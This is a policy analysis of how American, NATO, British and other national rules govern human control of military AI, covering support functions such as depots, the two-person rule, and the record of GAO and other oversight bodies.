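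The discretion test provides the best argument for keeping people in these jobs. If a decision is too important to leave to a company's employees, it seems odd to leave it to software that the company wrote. But officials apply the test mainly when they hire a contractor. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rule *207.503 Policy*, they must determine in writing that none of the functions "to be performed by contract" is inherently governmental or otherwise closed to the private sector. It is unclear whether an AI system performs a function "by contract" when a government employee uses it. Even if it does, routine supply and repair work usually involves little of the discretion that the test is meant to protect.

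This question already arises in the Pentagon's office work. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported in March that Google was introducing AI agents across the Pentagon's workforce of three million to automate routine jobs. The agents work independently on tasks that users assign. If a clerk gives a supply request to an agent, the clerk's job is still a government job, although the agent may do most of it. The workforce-mix instruction is much better suited to a case where a company offers to replace the clerk with its own employee.

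### Why munitions plants want fewer people

The basic rule of explosives safety is to expose the fewest people for the shortest time. The Pentagon's nuclear manual similarly requires the number of people in a nuclear weapon operation to be "held to the minimum consistent with the operations performed". The two-person rule, which comes next in the manual, stops that minimum from falling below two, with few exceptions. A plant that fills ordinary shells has no equivalent rule requiring people on the line.

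Suppose six workers at such a plant pour molten explosive into shell casings. An accident could kill all of them. The plant is safer if robots do the pouring while two people watch on screens from behind a blast wall. An official who insisted on keeping somebody beside the shells would violate the basic rule of the job.

The two people behind the wall are not exposed, so explosives safety doesn't rule out their jobs. A human-operation mandate could therefore apply to a munitions plant if it allowed people to supervise from a distance. But explosives safety would be no reason to keep them once the software could detect a blocked nozzle or a fire more reliably than they could. It also wouldn't require them to be able to fill shells without the robots, the ability that matters most if the purpose is to keep AI dependent on people.

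### Fear of the trusted insider

The two-person rule works as a requirement for human operation because it specifies how many people must be present, where they must be, and what they must know. It also gives each person a duty to stop the other. The Department of Defense has the military departments inspect units that handle nuclear weapons at least every 24 months, unless a senior official extends the interval. The rule is easier to check than a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", although an inspector still has to judge whether the second person understands the task.

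The rule requiring a second technician arose from fear of what one person could do with a nuclear weapon. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, unauthorised or accidental use might lead to war. The rule applies even when the first technician is highly competent and has passed every background check. It is harder to relax than the civilian requirements for train crews and reactor operators, which regulators can loosen when fewer people are equally safe, because better technology does not remove the need for a check on somebody who already has access.

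Supporters of human-operation mandates have a similar fear about AI with legitimate access to power plants and factories, and want people there who could refuse to help it. Militaries have accepted this reasoning for nuclear weapons and require a second person, since a single unauthorised act could be catastrophic and there are few enough weapons to make this affordable. At a fuel depot or an engine workshop, a second person at every machine would cost much more, and no single act would do comparable damage. The danger there would come from AI controlling many such places at once, which a rule written for a single weapon was not meant to prevent.

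## What do NATO and allied governments require?

NATO's principles for AI and Britain's military AI rules both cover supply, repairs and the running of bases, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Britain's rules are stricter. They require human control over all autonomous machines, not just weapons, and project teams must set out where people exercise that control. But neither NATO nor Britain requires that any particular job be done by a person. The French, Dutch and Australian positions concern only weapons.

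### NATO's six principles in an automated depot

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In its published summary, NATO commits itself and its members to six principles for the AI they develop or consider using:

- Lawfulness: AI must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply".
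- Explainability and traceability: people must be able to understand and review AI well enough, with checks by NATO or national bodies.
- Reliability: each application must have well-defined uses, and testing must cover its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: AI must allow "appropriate human-machine interaction", be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and have some means of stopping it if it misbehaves.
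- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take active steps to minimise unintended bias.

NATO's principles are similar to the Pentagon's five principles of 2020, but NATO made lawfulness a separate principle and called for human-machine interaction as well as the ability to switch a system off. NATO's principles "apply across all types of AI applications", and NATO expected to use AI in its offices and in mission support as well as in operations.

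Suppose a NATO army automates a spare-parts depot. AI forecasts what each unit will need and orders it, robots fetch the parts, and driverless lorries deliver them. The depot once had eighty workers and now has none, though a logistics officer at a headquarters two hours away is responsible for it.

This depot could probably satisfy all six principles. Lawfulness would require the lorries to obey traffic law and any human-operation mandate, unless the mandate exempts the army. The officer at headquarters provides clear human responsibility. For reliability, the army would have to define what the forecasts are for and test them for that purpose. Tests based only on peacetime orders would be hard to defend in a war, when units use up parts much faster.

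NATO's strategy mentions bias against people because of traits such as gender, and such bias could arise even at a parts depot. If the depot also stocked body armour, and its AI had learned from decades of orders by mostly male units, the AI might order too few of the sizes that fit women.

The governability principle comes closest to requiring a person, because systems must allow for "appropriate" human-machine interaction. For a warehouse, though, a weekly report on the officer's screen might be enough. Like the Pentagon's off-switch requirement, the principle does not require the army to keep anyone who could run the warehouse without the AI.

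The strategy acknowledges that AI can affect critical infrastructure and civil preparedness. It warns that a hostile state could exploit the weaknesses this creates. It proposes security certification and stress tests to address them, but does not propose keeping crews who could take over from the AI.

NATO's six principles cover only AI, so a depot whose machines only followed fixed instructions would fall outside them. The summary of NATO's October 2022 autonomy plan keeps that limit, applying the principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". For lethal autonomous weapons, it adds a separate set of guiding principles agreed at United Nations talks in 2019.

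### What NATO has added since 2021

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. At the time, Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the alliance had released only a summary with few details. In that summary, NATO keeps the six principles and adds ways to apply them, such as standards, assessment templates and a network of test centres that can check whether an application is safe and follows the principles.

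The revision also commits members to "measurable steps to integrate AI" into their forces through NATO's defence planning process, but it sets no comparable measure for human involvement. It discusses how AI will affect military and civilian jobs, and suggests retraining, new job roles and more technical experts in military operations in response. Under this approach, the army would manage the loss of the depot's eighty workers rather than treat it as a reason to keep them.

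NATO has since put more emphasis on speed. Its page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, describes a Rapid Adoption Action Plan that leaders endorsed in 2025. The plan aims to bring new products into members' armed forces within 24 months, and offers best practices to help governments improve their procedures and "accept risk".

In July 2026 leaders also backed the NATO Engine, a scheme to give defence companies access to factories, particularly civilian ones. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for defence, so a factory that makes both drone parts and washing machines could not claim the exemption for AI that runs both production lines. Arms production in civilian factories may therefore stay under civilian rules that would not apply to a dedicated arms plant.

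The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for turning the principles into practical guidance. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. According to NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022), the board produces toolkits, guides the alliance's own bodies and shares good practice with members. People who run AI projects inside NATO periodically assess their own work against the principles. National armed forces may use the toolkits if they wish. The board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

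The board's main planned product was a certification standard that NATO's own bodies would have to meet. The board began work on it at its first meeting in February 2023, but NATO's timeline of its technology work, which runs to July 2026, lists no finished standard. The board planned a "process standard", which covers how a team develops and manages its AI. Such a standard could certify the AI in the empty depot case if the team had followed the right steps.

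The principles bind NATO's members politically, since ministers endorsed them as part of a strategy rather than a treaty that parliaments ratify. The strategy calls them a "baseline" for members, some of which already had their own principles. It does not change existing national and international obligations, and it creates no court or penalty for governments that ignore the principles.

Political commitments can still influence governments. Allied forces share data and fight together, and an army that distrusts an ally's AI may refuse to connect to it. This gives governments a good reason to test their AI, but a much weaker reason to keep people working in supply depots, because allies care whether parts arrive and probably not whether a person or a machine packed them.

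### Britain's rules for AI across defence

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The UK Ministry of Defence calls its first part the principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI in the department. The publication applies to all the ministry's staff and to every kind of AI, from "back office" software to weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice.

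The rules cover, for example, AI for logistics planning and language models for human resources. They exclude search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. Machinery that performs only pre-programmed actions would usually be excluded too, because it involves no AI.

A team must assess the ethical risks of its AI at the start of a project and again if the project changes enough to alter them. It gives each use one of five ratings, based on how serious the harm could be and how likely it is. The organisation responsible, such as the Army, can approve a "minor" or "moderate" risk and may delegate the decision. A "major" risk goes to a body that oversees defence as a whole, such as the ministry's investment committee. "Severe" and "critical" risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI that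 applies physical force gets special attention, as do "novel and contentious" uses.

The spare-parts depot might well get a low rating, in which case the Army could approve it without asking the ministry. The rating depends on the risk that remains with safeguards working. If a robot could crush a worker, the team could lower the rating by having a supervisor watch the robots, fencing them off, or removing the workers. As in the Pentagon's safety standard, human supervision is one of several possible safeguards, and the presence of people is sometimes part of the hazard.

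JSP 936 is more demanding about human control. The ministry bases its policy on "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners prefer and the Pentagon avoids, and applies it more widely than campaigners usually do. A footnote about robots and autonomous systems requires enough human involvement to achieve control over their "operation and effects", and doesn't limit this to weapons. The ministry's approach to human factors also covers "administrative and support systems".

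Read strictly, this requires somebody to control the depot's driverless lorries. But the involvement must take place "throughout the AI-lifecycle", which begins long before a lorry is in use. An engineer who caps the lorries' speed and a planner who decides where they may go are both involved, and the ministry could argue that they control the lorries even if nobody watches them drive. Similarly, American commanders can exercise judgment over an attack before they launch the weapon.

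Two requirements make the British standard easier to check than the American one. For every context in which a system is used, somebody must set out where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable. The team must also analyse how it has divided the work between people and AI, to ensure that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. An inspector could ask to see both documents. If the first recorded that an officer reviewed the depot's performance every three months, the inspector could check whether the reviews took place, but would have little basis for objecting that three months was too long.

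The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out responsibly, but considers it much more likely that a team can find a way. A sensible argument supports this approach, since the same software may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, but it also means that the ministry closes no job to AI in advance.

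The ministry also allows AI to take over human decisions if it is no riskier. For example, if AI replaces people in planning routes, the risk of failure should be no greater than before. This closely resembles the American test for one-person train crews, and it has the same weakness for anyone who wants to require human operation.

One passage comes closer to what supporters of such a mandate want. The ministry considers it essential that training include unusual situations that "trigger reversionary ways of working", meaning a return to an older method when the AI cannot handle them. If the Army followed this advice at the depot, some staff would still be able to find and ship parts without the AI. But the training is for the system's users, and JSP 936 sets no minimum number of them. It only recommends that teams plan how many staff they will need and where.

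Teams can also depart from a requirement they cannot meet, but they must assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes much of JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It tells staff who cannot yet comply to plan how they will.

The campaign group Article 36 had objected to the wording of the 2022 policy that JSP 936 implements. Its *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* argued that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean "almost anything" and that the public was being told to leave the matter to the military. JSP 936 partly addresses this objection by requiring teams to explain where the involvement takes place. But the toolkit for rating ethical risks is in Part 2, which is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project that worked with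 the ministry's research laboratory. Outsiders can therefore see who approves severe risks but not the criteria for rating a risk as severe.

UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported that each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to take charge of applying the rules. Each organisation must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

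In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report that Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. They call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the ministry deploys AI. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, so transparency may be more useful, since it would let outsiders see whether the tests happen.

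Cole and Wilkinson also describe worries in Westminster about a "kill switch", because Britain relies on American technology. An army that could run its depots without AI would be less vulnerable to a foreign supplier turning the software off, so a government has a reason to preserve manual skills even if it does not fear the AI itself.

### France, the Netherlands and Australia

France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion on lethal weapons in April 2021. It advised France to reject fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own mission without the chain of command. It accepted partially autonomous weapons under conditions, including that commanders set the limits within which the weapon acts.

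The French categories don't match the Pentagon's. A loitering munition that searches an assigned area and chooses which rocket launchers to attack is autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Under the French opinion, it might be only partially autonomous because a commander has set the target type and the area. France can therefore reject "fully autonomous" weapons and still buy some that the Pentagon would send for senior review.

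Dutch government advisers reached a similar position in 2015. They placed human control in a "wider loop", in which people choose the target, the weapon and the circumstances of the attack before anyone activates the weapon. This relies more on planners than on whoever is on duty when the weapon strikes. The government broadly accepted the advisers' position.

Australia described a "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks. People exercise control at every stage, from design and legal review through training to orders in the field, so they don't have to make all the judgments at one point. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional development, calls the country's position in those talks "permissive in form". It notes that 42 states, not including Australia, advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

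None of these three positions would apply to the spare-parts depot. France and the Netherlands have also accepted NATO's principles, which would apply to it. Australia is not a NATO member, but all three countries endorsed a broader American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

### The Political Declaration

The United States presented the first version of the Declaration at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and a revised version that November. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the final text, which describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. It describes autonomy as involving a system that operates "without further human intervention after activation". The measures apply to "military AI capabilities",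 but the text does not define that phrase or name any support function.

In their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that, besides weapons, the phrase covers systems that support decisions "from the battlefield to the boardroom", such as those for payroll, accounting and recruitment. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration, so his reading carries some weight. Their list does not mention warehouses or power plants, though an American fact sheet they quote gives logistics as an example of how AI will change armed forces. If the Declaration covers payroll software, it would be strange for it to exclude software that replaces depot staff.

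The Declaration has ten measures. States should make their armed forces adopt the principles, take steps such as legal reviews, and minimise unintended bias. They should give each AI system well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, and let their own defence staff audit how it was developed. The other measures concern people more directly:

- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", which include weapons but are not limited to them.
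- Relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care".
- People who use AI or approve its use should have enough training to judge it sensibly and to avoid trusting it too readily.
- Safeguards should reduce the risk of failures, for example by making it possible to switch off a system that misbehaves.

AI that controls a naval base's electricity seems to be a high-consequence application, so under the Declaration a senior official should oversee its development and installation. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review only for weapons. But Steene and Jenks point out that the Declaration's oversight measure does not cover use. Once the controller is running, the Declaration relies on care, training and safeguards, and a state could satisfy all three without keeping anyone on duty at the controls.

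The commentary's example of a safeguard is a system on some space rockets that monitors the flight and destroys the rocket if it goes wrong. It replaces a person who has to watch a screen and press a button, and it reacts much faster, which gives a greater margin of safety. This is a good example for preventing accidents, but it shows that the safeguards have little to do with keeping people in a job.

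The final version is also looser than the first. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, the February text said militaries should design AI systems so that people could deactivate them, while the November text listed deactivation as one example of a suitable safeguard. The November text also dropped the call for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

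Steene and Jenks put the number of states endorsing the Declaration at 32 on 1 November 2023. Later that month, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a Pentagon news article by Vergun, put it at 47, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Endorsing states promise to carry out the Declaration's measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. The Declaration is not legally binding and does not change any state's obligations under international law.

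The Declaration's status in late 2026 is hard to determine. It has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, so a government could stop following it without formally leaving. In October 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked how the country was working with others to regulate military AI. In its answer, published in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the government mentioned a United Nations resolution, NATO and a series of international summits, but not the Declaration. This omission is weak evidence that the Declaration has lost influence, since the answer was only a paragraph long.

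The Declaration still suits one part of American policy, the preference for voluntary guidelines over a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported that preference in November.

### China and Russia

China did not endorse the Declaration. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023 that analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. But in its own December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for efforts to ensure that people could suspend them at any time. As written, this is firmer than the Pentagon's human judgment standard, which does not require that people be able to stop every weapon after launch.

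China would ban a much narrower set of weapons. In papers for the United Nations talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would need all five features to be banned, so the ban would not cover one that can be switched off. China can therefore support a ban and still develop most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces are likely to want.

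In November 2026 China and the United States reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The phrase "military AI decisions" could include decisions about supply. But "involve" is a weak word, and a summary by one side's finance minister is a poor basis for concluding that either country must keep humans involved in supply decisions.

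Russia accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide how. It has argued in papers for the United Nations talks that existing humanitarian law makes a new treaty unnecessary. The United States also prefers flexible wording and opposes a binding treaty, although it has published a much more detailed review procedure for its own weapons. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report, negotiators from both countries removed safeguards from a draft text on AI weapons.

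Russia's conduct is harder to reconcile with its stated support for human control. Cole and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Russia could perhaps reply that whoever launched the drone exercised control by choosing where and when to send it. The French, Dutch and American positions all allow some version of that argument, though with stricter conditions on what the person must consider first.

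### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it covers | What it asks of a person | Legal force | Does it reach support functions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NATO's principles (2021) | All AI in defence | Judgment, care and clear responsibility | Political commitment by members | Yes |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | AI across defence, except low-risk everyday tools | Involvement suited to the context, which the team must set out | Internal policy that binds ministry staff | Yes, and it names logistics planning |
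| French ethics committee's opinion (2021) | Lethal weapons with autonomous functions | Commanders set the limits within which a weapon acts | Advice to the minister | No |
| Dutch "wider loop" position (2015) | Autonomous weapons | Choose the target, weapon and circumstances before activation | Government policy | No |
| Australia's "system of control" (2019) | Autonomous weapons | Exercise control at several stages, from design to use | Statement of national practice | No |
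| Political Declaration (2023) | "Military AI capabilities", which the text does not define | Care, training, and senior oversight of high-consequence systems | Not legally binding | Probably, according to Steene and Jenks |
| China's position papers (from 2018) | Military AI, with the firmest language on weapons | Keep weapons under human control and be able to suspend them | Statement of policy | Not clearly |
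| Russia's papers for the UN talks | Autonomous weapons | Control in whatever form each state chooses | Statement of policy | No |

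## Who is bound by the rules, and who checks?

Directive 3000.09 and the Responsible AI programme bind the Pentagon's own people, and most of those who check compliance also work there. A soldier who ignored the directive could in theory face a court-martial, but most of its wording would be hard to use in a prosecution. Companies must do only what their contracts require, and the public has almost no way to object or sue. The best outside evidence on compliance comes from GAO, the audit office of Congress. In October 2026 it reported that much of the Responsible AI plan was unfinished and that most posts in the office running it were empty. The Pentagon does not disclose which weapons have gone through senior review.

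### Orders, contracts and punishments

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for service members, makes it an offence to disobey a lawful general order or regulation, including one issued by the Secretary of Defense. The maximum sentence includes two years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, and a service member can be guilty without having read the order. But not every Pentagon policy can be enforced under Article 92. The *Manual for Courts-Martial* says that regulations which only supply general guidelines may not be enforceable, and military courts look for a rule that sets out what individuals must or must not do.

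Most of Directive 3000.09 assigns tasks to offices. The most likely basis for a prosecution is the requirement that people who authorise, direct or operate weapons do so with "appropriate care", but a prosecutor would have to show what that meant in the particular case. Dereliction of duty, another offence under Article 92, might be easier to prove. It covers neglect of a duty that the service member knew or should have known about, and the duty can come from a local procedure. A unit's written procedure requiring an operator to stay at the abort button would be much easier to enforce than the directive.

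Suppose engineers retrain the loitering munition on new images, a programme manager decides that the change is too small for a new senior review, and the munition then destroys a civilian truck. If the manager is a colonel, the Army could consider a charge, but the colonel could reply that the directive sets no threshold for a substantial change. If the manager is a civilian, Article 92 normally doesn't apply, and the usual penalty for breaking an internal policy is discipline or dismissal. Two of the three officials who approve a weapon at each stage are also civilians. The President can dismiss them, but a court-martial could not normally try them for approving a weapon carelessly.

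Because the directive does not bind companies, the Pentagon has to write any requirement for a manufacturer, such as an abort button or an inspector on the production line, into the contract. A company that breaks the contract may lose its payment or the contract itself. If it lies about complying, it also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. An engineer inside a defence firm therefore has more legal power than most outsiders. But the suit can succeed only if the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay, and a court will probably doubt that it did if officials knew the truth and paid anyway.

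### Why outsiders can seldom object or sue

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it, as the railroad agency did before it required two-person crews. The Act exempts rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function", and separately exempts internal management and statements of policy. The Pentagon therefore had no duty to consult the public about the 2023 directive. The briefing for civil society groups that Human Rights Watch described took place five days after the Pentagon issued the directive.

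Purchasing rules are a partial exception, because another law requires agencies to seek comments on purchasing policies that would impose significant costs on contractors. If the Pentagon proposed requiring all its suppliers to keep people on their production lines, the suppliers could object before the rule took effect.

Lawsuits are also difficult, because anyone who sues must show a concrete injury that a court could remedy. The railroads could do this easily because the crew rule made them pay for a second crew member. Someone who fears that automated bases make an AI takeover more likely has no such injury. A mechanic who loses a depot job to a robot does, but would also need to identify a rule that the Pentagon had broken, and neither the directive nor Responsible AI entitles anyone to a job.

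Courts sometimes make agencies follow their own internal rules, mainly when those rules are meant to protect the person suing. Directive 3000.09 exists largely to protect people near a battlefield, who would struggle to bring a case in an American court. The Administrative Procedure Act also excludes review of military authority "exercised in the field in time of war".

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government for negligence over injuries that arise from their service. A sergeant crushed by an automated crane at an Army depot, for example, could not sue the Army. The crane's manufacturer may also have a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the crane met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Such lawsuits often force companies in civilian industry to reveal what went wrong, but the sergeant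 would depend mostly on the Army's own investigation to find out.

### What GAO found

GAO is one of the few outside bodies with internal access to military AI. It undertook its review because of a provision in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, and published the results on 14 October 2026. GAO examined Responsible AI rather than the senior review of weapons, so its work is more relevant to support functions, which Responsible AI is supposed to cover and the senior review does not.

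The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists these as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and the case summaries were current through March 2026. The table gives the main answers. The "tenets" are the six priority areas that the Pentagon set for Responsible AI in 2021.

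| Subject | Answers about the ten uses |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements | Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their chosen use matched the tenets |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected continuous monitoring of the AI's outputs, and three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six said their offices had identified some, and four said they had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
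| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |

The answers on monitoring are the most relevant to human control. The Pentagon's "governable" principle requires an off switch, which is useful only if a person or software notices that the AI is misbehaving. Three of the ten respondents did not know whether there would be continuous monitoring. The other seven expected it, but they may have meant monitoring by software, since the principle does not require a person to do it.

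The four uses with no matching requirements are harder to interpret. A project might test its AI thoroughly under an older safety rule without connecting the test to any of the tenets. But if nobody has written the tenets into a project's requirements, its testers have no particular reason to check for them.

GAO names automatic target recognition and agentic AI among the ten uses it examined. Target recognition is close to the use of force even when a person decides whether to fire. Agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself, could be used to plan an attack or to order spare parts. The totals combine all ten uses, so readers cannot tell from them whether support functions get less oversight than weapons. GAO's choice of organisations also favours combat and intelligence. It did not survey the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies much of the military's fuel and spare parts,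 although the services it did survey run large supply systems of their own.

GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are. Each organisation also reported on its own work, so I expect the answers make the situation look better than it is, though some respondents may not have known what a colleague was doing.

A fuller check would need a complete list of the Pentagon's AI, which the Pentagon does not seem to have. The chief AI office's count of 378 uses in February 2026 relied on available data, and EconoTimes reports that officials thought the real number was probably higher. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, put the number of unclassified AI-related projects at more than 800, many of them still in testing. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because a project is not the same as a use.

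### An unfinished plan and an office of three

In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pentagon issued its Responsible AI plan, the chief AI office's records showed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny. Many of the 64 are administrative, so an unfinished one may mean that a project team lacks a tool or procedure the plan promised, not necessarily that an unsafe system is in use.

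The main forum for resolving such problems is the Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from May 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other parts of the Pentagon were doing while it built its own oversight structure. The council is meeting again, but GAO found that it still had no charter setting out its duties and meeting schedule, and warned that it could stop meeting again.

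A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the chief AI office, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Three people are too few to inspect 378 uses of AI in any depth, though they could write guidance for the whole Pentagon.

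The plan leaves most of the work to the military services and agencies, so the division was not meant to act as an inspector. Officials told GAO that its job was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers".

The Marine Corps told GAO that the central Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so projects there could not use them. The Air Force complained that companies gave it too little information about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. Its staff may therefore be responsible for checking models that the companies will not let them examine.

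GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. EconoTimes notes that GAO set no completion date, and GAO cannot compel the Pentagon to act. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier AI recommendations that were still open in May 2026.

Agreement may not lead to quick action. In an earlier report, GAO recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it would need more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Until the Pentagon finishes identifying its AI workers, it will be hard to judge whether an oversight office has enough qualified people.

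### The other offices that check

The Pentagon's Inspector General, an internal watchdog that also reports to Congress, had found related problems two years earlier with the basic documents that give the chief AI office its powers (*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2024). The Deputy Secretary had ordered a charter for the office by 1 June 2022, but it was still a draft in June 2024. Officials told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about what the office was responsible for. They attributed the delay to the amount of coordination the charter needed and a shortage of people who publish policies.

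The official who replied neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but provided a missing implementation plan that had since been approved. GAO's 2026 report refers to a chartering directive for the chief AI officer, so the Pentagon has evidently issued that missing document too. The DoD Inspector General had also planned to examine how the office bought and developed AI, but limited the evaluation to strategy and policy and left the rest for a possible future one. Its main concern was that the delays might keep the Pentagon from getting the "full benefits" of AI, and it did not investigate whether people stayed in control of any systems.

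The same evaluation describes the Responsible AI toolkit, which is meant to help project teams follow the ethical principles, as voluntary. President Trump dismissed the Inspector General, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled that such dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

In August 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI officer stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary and began reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, thought the change signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters answered that it would bring research and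 deployment together and get AI to the battlefield sooner.

The move also affects oversight, although both sides were arguing about how fast the Pentagon would adopt AI. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the chief AI officer's office as a member of the working group that supports the senior review. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is one of the three officials who then decide whether a weapon may enter formal development. A member of the AI officer's staff who doubts a weapon may now have to contradict the Under Secretary, a boss whose main job is to develop new technology. The old arrangement was not neutral either, because the AI officer was already responsible for speeding up adoption, but it kept the two offices in separate chains of command.

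The director of operational test and evaluation, whose office oversees testing of weapons under realistic conditions, is also represented on the working group. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere. The military services do run their own tests, but they often want the weapons they are testing, and a central office can question whether a test was too easy.

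Testing rules had other weaknesses. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a December 2025 GAO report with 13 recommendations. GAO found that Pentagon-wide policies did not fully follow leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. Early involvement should make testing faster and better, because engineers can correct a fault before they build more on top of it, but the Pentagon needs testers to do this. In June 2026, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if an update to Directive 3000.09 compressed testing.

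Military lawyers are another check. Judge advocates serve in units across the armed forces and advise commanders, according to a CNN report on KTVZ's site. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. The lawyers below them still had to advise on whether an attack was lawful, but they may have become more reluctant to give unwelcome advice. There is no public evidence that the removals have changed the outcome of any weapon's legal review.

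### How many weapons have gone through senior review?

In 2019, seven years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. Human Rights Watch cites a report from the same year in which the Congressional Research Service also said it knew of none.

Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or any that needed it had received a waiver. Some officials may also not have asked for a review, which is plausible given Scharre's account of how obscure the 2012 process was. A service could also design a weapon to stay within an exemption, for example by having an operator select each target. The rule would then have influenced the design without affecting the number of reviews.

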